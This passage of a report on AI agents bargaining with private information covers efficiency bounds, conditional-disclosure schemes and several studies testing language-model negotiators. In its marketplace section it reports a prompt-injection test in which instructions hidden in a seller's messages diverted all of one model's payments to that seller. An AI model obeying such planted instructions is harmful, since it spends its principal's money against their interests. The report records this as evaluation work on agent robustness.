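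The punishment can be much milder than a refusal to trade. Suppose the programs fall back on a $50 posted price when either side withholds its figure. A buyer with value v expects to gain v²/400 dollars from mutual disclosure. From the posted price, it expects (v − 50)/2 dollars if its value is above $50 and nothing otherwise. For a buyer above $50, disclosure is better by (100 − v)²/400 dollars, which is never negative, and by symmetry the same holds for sellers. Two agents with incompatible programs would still gain $12.50 together on average, so the designer loses little by trying the arrangement.

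Conditional disclosure helps when a trader's proof of its valuation would also reveal other information. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, so the country keeps them out and the war begins. Likewise, a firm that showed its job queue to prove how much it values compute might reveal an unannounced product to a competitor. If that exposure would cost the firm $30, it would not show the queue for an expected gain of $12.25, but it would if the other program had committed to using the queue only to set the price.

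### Programs that check each other

The simplest version requires identical programs, which is practical if a platform publishes one for everybody. If two firms write their own programs, each program has to predict what the other will do, perhaps by running it. But if each program discloses only after checking that the other would disclose, each check starts another and the process never ends.

DiGiovanni and Clifton break the loop by making the programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, ε, at each level of checking. The programs share the same random numbers, so they do this together. The price is a small opportunity to cheat. If no trader can gain more than $100, a cheat can gain at most

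100 × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1] dollars,

or about $2 when ε is 1%. A lower ε reduces this further but lengthens the calculation. The proof relies on two such levels in a row to end the checks, which takes about 10,000 levels on average at 1%. The programs call each other more than once at each level, so they would need to store and reuse results to finish at all.

The theorem also doesn't determine which outcome the programs will choose. If the buyer's and seller's programs each require 60% of the gain, they cannot agree even when both know the exact figures. Efficient trade is one of many possible equilibria, some of which involve no trade.

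### How far AI agents could meet the conditions

AI agents can show each other how they make decisions more easily than people can, because they can share their code. But reading an agent's code might expose its private information before the other side has disclosed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose placing copies of both agents in a secure box. The copies inspect each other in full, and the box releases only the actions and information that their programs have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

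Reading an agent's code does not guarantee understanding it. A language model's commitments may be implicit in billions of weights, and two independently trained models may be unable to verify each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that different implementations may be incompatible. A short conventional program that controls the payment and disclosure would be easier to verify than the model whose output it uses.

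Cryptography can limit what an agent reveals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes claims with selective disclosure, which could let an agent prove that it has sufficient funds without revealing its account balance. Similarly, two agents could prove that the buyer's maximum price exceeds the seller's minimum without revealing either price.

Like attestation, these tools verify only the figure the agent holds. If the principals have already shaded their limits to $55 and $58.33, the agents disclose those figures truthfully and still miss the $20 gain. Conditional disclosure solves the problem only where the other side can check the private value itself, and the commitments don't make that check easier.

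### Leaks, copies and deals that nobody can undo

Sometimes the decision to buy reveals the information being sold. Suppose a laboratory sells the answer to whether a new chip design works, and the buyer tells its agent to buy only if it does. If the agent declines, its principal learns for free that the design does not work, even if the program has deleted everything. A large dataset is much safer, since one refusal reveals very little of it.

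Proving facts about the data without showing it has a similar weakness. Stephenson and colleagues point out that just learning that a problem has a solution can save rivals years of work. The buyer may also fail to ask about an important flaw. In their example, a buyer that wants a forklift receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, but the product is an elephant.

An agent that inspects everything on offer can still be misled by what the seller left out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises its estimate to 40%, but a further fact would lower it to 20%. Under the paper's scoring rule, the first fact alone appears twice as valuable as both together, so a seller that knows both has a reason to offer only the first.

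They propose that the inspecting agent should also be able to buy information about the information on offer, perhaps from a competing seller, and keep what it has bought for the final decision. For example, an agent that learns that raw legumes are toxic, and then that boiling removes the toxin, needs both facts when it decides what to eat.

The environment can also leak. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that isolation must cover the model's calculations, the agent's stored state, its tools and its messages to other agents. An inspector that searches the web could leak part of the data in its query. Schlegel and Sun also list attacks that extract secrets from sealed processors by observing timing or patterns of memory use.

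Deleting data inside the environment doesn't affect copies outside it. A seller that promises to delete its data may still have a backup, so the buyer can't rely on exclusive use. The buyer can also copy the data after a sale, and Arrow noted that a single purchaser can destroy the seller's monopoly this way. It is safer to run the buyer's program on the data once, inside the environment, and release only the result. This suits a buyer that wants one forecast or one trained model, but not a buyer that needs to search the data every day.

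Automatic exchange also makes mistakes hard to undo. If an inspector pays $70 for data that it wrongly values at $90, the seller can refund the money, but nobody can be sure that the buyer has deleted the data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a principal approve irreversible or expensive deals and that contracts include a cancellation period, but notes that cancellation works only at human speed.

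Both safeguards conflict with conditional disclosure. If a principal reviews a deal after the agents have exchanged their figures, it can learn the other side's figure and then refuse the deal, which the commitment should prevent. The principal therefore has to approve purchases in advance, by setting a budget and conditions, and accept whatever its agent does within them.

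## Testing how AI agents bargain

The number of worthwhile trades a market loses depends on how its agents bargain. The theorem assumes that traders find their best replies, but a designer can't tell from a model's general ability whether it will. The designer can test the agents by assigning values to buyers and costs to sellers, letting them bargain, and comparing the gains they achieve with the gains that were possible. Records from a live market are less useful because they don't show whether a trade would have benefited both sides when a negotiation failed.

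### A test with known values

The compute example can serve as a test. For each encounter, the tester draws a value and a cost at random between $0 and $100, then tells the buyer's agent the value and the seller's agent the cost. The tester also tells both agents how the numbers are drawn, because the theoretical benchmarks assume that traders know this.

The seller's cost exceeds the buyer's value in half of the encounters, and the test should keep these pairs. Two agents that always made a deal would complete every worthwhile trade, but their losses on these pairs would exactly cancel the gains.

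The agents should make binding offers through one channel and talk through another. If they only talk, software has to infer which prices they meant. Albayaydh and Zhao's software recorded 3 failures in 30 free-form negotiations, but the transcripts showed that two of them were clear agreements in a format the software did not recognise.

The main result is the share of available gains that the agents realise. The tester adds up value minus cost over all completed deals, including those where cost exceeded value, and divides by the total gains available in the same encounters. The tester then compares this share with the benchmarks in this example, which are 100% for the first-best and 84% for the second-best. If the agents play the equilibrium behind that 84%, a test of 1,000 encounters measures their share to within about 2.6 percentage points, 95% of the time. With 100 encounters, the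 margin is about 8 points, almost the whole difference between the second-best and a posted price.

The tester should also count loss-making deals, in which a buyer pays more than its value or a seller accepts less than its cost. To measure shading, the tester compares an agent's offers with its private value or cost. In a single round of sealed offers under the midpoint rule, a buyer with a value of $80 bids $80 if it is honest, $61.67 in the second-best equilibrium, and $53.33 if it thinks only one step ahead. When agents haggle, the highest price a buyer offered before a negotiation failed is a better measure than its opening offer, because agents expect to move from their opening offers.

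Running the same encounters at a posted price of $50 provides a control. An agent can't gain by bluffing there, so if it refuses a profitable price or accepts a losing one, it has made a mistake.

### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2025 as buyers and sellers of consumer goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon, with private information on both sides. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself. All 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, 400 of which offered gains from trade.

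The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they alternated for up to ten rounds. Each agent knew its own limit and the item's past price range, but not the other's limit. Agents could make or answer a formal offer, send a message, look up past prices, or quit.

The table shows the results for the 400 listings where trade was worthwhile. The surplus share is the part of the gains that the model captured when it made a deal.

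| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as seller | Opening price ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 2.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 2.14 |

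The model o3 bargained hardest and also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at three times its cost and then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, the fastest of any seller. As a buyer, it conceded the most slowly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the softest buyer, conceded 67% of its remaining margin per round, yet it gained the least and walked away most often, so a more accommodating agent doesn't necessarily lead to more trade.

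Sellers took most of the gains in nearly every pairing, probably partly because they named the first price. When DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself, the two sides split the gains almost equally, but when o3 bargained with itself, the seller took 68%.

When trade was worthwhile, every model accepted a loss in under 1% of negotiations. When it was not, any deal meant a loss for at least one side, and sellers accepted losses more often than buyers. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 23 of 200 such cases (11.5%), Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3.5%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to strong buyers pressuring weaker sellers. DeepSeek-V3 does not fit that explanation well, because it captured the smallest share of any seller but sold to o3 at a loss in only 0.5% of cases. Getting a good price and respecting a limit seem to be partly separate abilities, so a test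 should measure both.

### Why a deal rate is not a share of gains

The deal rates of 86% to 98% are not directly comparable with the second-best of 84% in the compute example, which is a share of the possible gains. A deal rate counts a missed gain of $1 and a missed gain of $90 equally. The second-best rule completes only 56% of worthwhile trades in that example, but it realises 84% of the gains because the trades it misses are small. Agents that completed 90% of worthwhile trades could realise less than 84% of the gains if they missed the most valuable trades.

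The benchmark also depends on the distribution of values and costs. Liu and colleagues proved that the second-best can be barely more than half of the first-best, and it can also be nearly all of it. Bergemann and colleagues drew sellers' costs from 60% to 90% of the item's lowest past price, and buyers' values from 40% of that price to slightly above the highest past price. For a Craigslist item listed at $200, costs range from $60 to $90 and values from $40 to $210. For a Dyson hair dryer from the Amazon listings that had sold for $365 to $430, costs range from about $219 to $329 and values from about $146 to $436.

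Applying Myerson and Satterthwaite's budget test to these ranges gives the following benchmarks.

| Good | Smallest gain that trades under the second-best rule | Worthwhile trades completed | Gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of compute | $25 | 56% | 84% |
| Craigslist item listed at $200 | $14 | 89% | 99% |
| Dyson hair dryer | $46 | 72% | 92% |

Two agents that realised 90% of the gains from trade would therefore exceed the bound for compute but fall well below it for the Craigslist item.

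In these three examples, the second-best rule also completes as many worthwhile trades as any unsubsidised rule can, if both sides know the ranges of each other's limits and play their best replies. Across all pairings, the five models completed about 94% of worthwhile trades, more than this maximum for either consumer good. They were therefore probably conceding more than traders playing their best replies would. The theorem allows this, and the agents could hardly have calculated best replies without knowing the ranges.

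### Newer models and one hidden figure

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured the share of gains directly in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including the newer GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In each, a buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity of goods and a total payment. Both knew the seller's cost, but only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low.

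In the main tests, agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the first-best gains. The three strongest models averaged 98.9% of the gains, the middle three 96.4%, and the three weakest 91.0%. Pairs that reached a deal could still lose gains by choosing the wrong quantity.

The right benchmark for these results is 100% of the possible gains from trade, because every pair had something to gain and best-replying traders would have realised practically all of it. Even the strongest models fell slightly short of that. The results don't show agents beating the second-best, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when both sides have private information.

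The agents also took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. After applying the discount factors the agents were told to use, Liang and Xu found that only 66% of the first-best gains remained. This figure is a stress test, since a round between language models takes seconds, but it would matter if a person had to approve each offer.

The weakest models accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest, although every agent had instructions to reject such contracts. A simple program that calculates profit before the agent accepts would prevent these losses when the profit is known.

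A model's ability did not reliably predict which model got the larger share of the gains. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better, but Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to strong models from other companies. The discount factors in the prompts mattered far more than ability, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the test's design explained. A principal can choose its agent's discount factor even if delay does not hurt the principal, which gives it another way to bargain strategically through the agent.

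### Do agents see that honesty is safe?

VCG and McAfee's trade-reduction rule make honesty the best choice, but this helps only if agents recognise it. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in second-price auctions, where an honest bid is always best. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were whole dollars from $0 to $49. All four bid too little on average, unlike people, who usually bid too much in such auctions. The average shortfall ranged from $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B.

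The error largely disappeared in an equivalent auction with a rising price, where the agent only had to decide at each price whether to stay in or leave. Gemma's average underbid fell from $5.30 to $0.30, and GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50. Zhu and colleagues also found that listing the possible outcomes roughly halved the errors, while asking agents to think about their opponents' beliefs made the errors worse overall.

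The agents' explanations poorly predicted their bids. Some prompts improved the bids even though the agents' stated plans showed no more understanding, while others changed the plans without improving the bids. Testers should therefore judge agents by their bids rather than by whether they can explain the rule. More capable models already bid almost honestly, so a better interface had little to correct.

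Errors of this size would matter in a bilateral market. Gemma underbid by an average of about 11% of the range of values. If buyers in the compute example always understated their values by $11 and sellers always overstated their costs by $11, VCG would lose about $2.07 of gains per encounter. The second-best rule loses $2.60 without any subsidy, so most of the benefit of subsidizing VCG would disappear.

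Checking only who wins may not reveal inaccurate bidding. The two models that Albayaydh and Zhao compared differed greatly in how often they bid their exact value, yet the item went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial. The values were far enough apart that small errors did not change the winner. With closer values, such errors would be more likely to do so.

Tests of rules that match participants by their ranked preferences, without prices, provide similar evidence. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that language-model agents reported their preferences honestly much more often than people did under comparable rules. The rules also generally produced more efficient and stable matches than free negotiation did. But agents sometimes reported honestly less often under a rule where no one can gain by misreporting, whatever others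 do, than under a rule without that guarantee.

### Two test marketplaces

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week-long market for employees' belongings that Anthropic ran in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, then gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded over the company's chat system without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

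Three parallel runs, with no real exchanges, helped measure how the choice of model affected deals. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. People didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of these two runs and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

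Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or the chance of a sale. Sellers who gave such instructions received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference. Some of them may have inflated their figures to their own agent, as the theory predicts, or they may have owned better things. Anthropic could not distinguish between these explanations without knowing what the goods were worth to them. For the same reason, the results cannot show what share of the possible gains the agents realised.

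Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulated 100 customers and 300 businesses, with agents on both sides. It measured customers' gains (what their purchases were worth to them minus what they paid) but not the businesses' costs. When the agents started with the three best matches, several models came close to the best possible result.

The agents did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. As the limit on search results rose from 3 to 100, GPT-5's score fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 1,800 to 600. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. They also strongly favoured the first proposal they received. GPT-4o accepted it every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time.

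This weakens the case for adding more traders to get around the theorem. Rival sellers push prices down only if buyers compare offers. If agents buy from whoever answers first, businesses will compete on speed, so a market may do better to collect offers for a short period and show them all together.

Microsoft also tested buyers against sellers that tried to manipulate them. Instructions hidden in a seller's messages diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to that seller, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Bargaining tests without manipulative opponents would miss this weakness.

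### How people bargain

The closest real-world comparison with human bargaining is eBay's Best Offer system, in which buyers and sellers make alternating offers. In 2020, Matthew Backus and colleagues studied more than 25 million of these negotiations. According to Bergemann and colleagues' summary, more patient buyers got lower prices, experienced traders captured more of the gains, and people bargained differently over cheap and expensive items. Agents showed some of the same patterns. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 17% of the gains when its limits were lowest and 30% when they were highest, while o3's share hardly changed.

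Offers on eBay do not directly reveal what the goods were worth to each side. Bradley Larsen estimated ranges for these private values in wholesale used-car auctions, where a buyer and seller bargain if the bidding fails to reach the seller's secret reserve price. Using more than a quarter of a million cases, he found that real bargaining fell short of even the second-best for those values. Professional traders therefore lost some gains that the theorem did not require them to lose, so AI agents could improve on their results without contradicting the theorem.

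Laboratory experiments avoid the estimation problem by assigning the values. Kathleen Valley and colleagues reported in 2002 that when one buyer and one seller could talk before making their offers, they realised more of the gains from trade than the theoretical maximum.

### How talk could beat the bound

Traders cannot beat the second-best outcome by talking if both play their best replies, because the theorem also covers conversation. A buyer that could get a better price by claiming a value of $50 would do so in conversation as well as in a bid.

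Talk can still help such traders reach the second-best. The midpoint rule has many equilibria, including one with almost no trade, and talking can help the two sides settle on a better one. A shared convention, such as splitting the difference, also prevents deals from failing when both sides want to trade but expect different prices. These effects explain results of up to 84% in the compute example, but not higher ones.

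Gains from trade can exceed 84% of the first-best only if some traders tell the truth when lying would earn them more. They may dislike lying to someone they are talking to, or expect honesty in return. If half of the traders on each side report honestly under the midpoint rule and the rest shade their reports as in the second-best equilibrium, the gains average $15.63 per encounter, or 94% of the first-best. Language models trained to be helpful and honest might also report truthfully, and two such agents could easily exceed the 84% bound in a test.

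The extra efficiency lasts only if something stops honest traders from switching to shading. In this mixed market, an honest trader gains $6.77 on average and a shading trader gains $8.86. A principal that compares the two will tell its agent to shade, and a developer that trains agents on profit will also push them toward shading.

The available evidence shows that talk between agents affects how they split the gains, but not that it lifts total gains above the bound. When Liang and Xu limited agents to numerical offers, buyers using GPT-5-mini increased their share of the gains from 42% to 51%, while the split shifted towards sellers with two of Google's models. A direct test would run the compute example with and without messages, then let principals revise their instructions after seeing the results. If gains stayed above 84% after several revisions, honesty or conventions would be having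 a lasting effect.

### What happens when agents train to win

Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models to negotiate, first by having them imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself. This imitation made the models hold out for better terms. The table shows the results for the larger model, with 14 billion parameters, against GPT-4.1. The last column estimates the share of the available gains that the model captured. It is the deal rate multiplied by the surplus share, so failed negotiations count as zero.

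| Role and training | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Overall share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, untrained | 97% | 23% | 23% |
| Buyer, after imitation | 72% | 45% | 32% |
| Buyer, after reinforcement learning | 96% | 22% | 21% |
| Seller, untrained | 97% | 39% | 38% |
| Seller, after imitation | 49% | 58% | 29% |
| Seller, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 40% | 40% |

The tougher buyer gained more for its principal even though it completed far fewer worthwhile trades. A principal would want this agent, but the market as a whole would lose. The tougher seller bargained too hard and gained less, so a developer that measured only the price in completed deals would have chosen the wrong model.

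The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model practised against GPT-4.1 and received a score for each negotiation. Deal rates recovered, but the share of the gains fell back to roughly where it had started, because the scoring gave the model little reason to refuse a bad deal. A deal could earn points for surplus, while a sensible refusal and a loss-making deal both earned none. When the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model was selling to o3-mini, loss-making deals where no trade was worthwhile fell from 4% to 0.25% after imitation, then rose to 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

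Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalising deals below an agent's limit and training against a variety of opponents. These changes would protect the principal, but they would not make agents take the other side's missed gains into account. Earlier programs learned similar tactics from eBay data and outperformed people by making more aggressive opening offers and bargaining for longer.

### How such tests can mislead

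Most tests put the agent's true limit in its prompt. In a real market, the principal chooses what limit to give the agent and may misstate it to get a better deal. Agents can therefore be honest and trade efficiently in a test even if they would do neither under real principals' instructions. Liang and Xu cite an experiment in which people wrote the instructions for the same model, and differences between the people carried over into the results and even grew. A better test would tell human principals what the good is worth, let them instruct their agents, and pay them according to the outcome.

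Prompts can also give agents a strategy. Bergemann and colleagues told every agent to consider aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions, so their results do not show whether the models would have bargained that way unprompted. Liang and Xu gave agents the rules and odds but not the equilibrium strategy, which better tests whether agents can work out that strategy themselves.

When agents bargain only once, they have no prospect of future business, which can keep partners honest. Rival sellers also can't learn to keep prices high, and principals can't adapt. In a repeated test, the agents should keep their identities and histories in some runs and lose them in others, because a market where agents can easily switch to new wallets may resemble the runs without them.

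Testing a model against itself can make bargaining look easier or fairer than it is, because two copies may share a sense of a reasonable price and recognise the same signals. When they bargained with themselves, Qwen models gave buyers 70% of the gains on average and OpenAI's gave them 40%. These results don't show what happens when a Qwen model bargains with an OpenAI model. As a seller in Bergemann's test, o3 took 68% of the gains against itself and 88% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. A market open to any agent should therefore test mixed pairs, and repeat the test whenever a widely used model changes.
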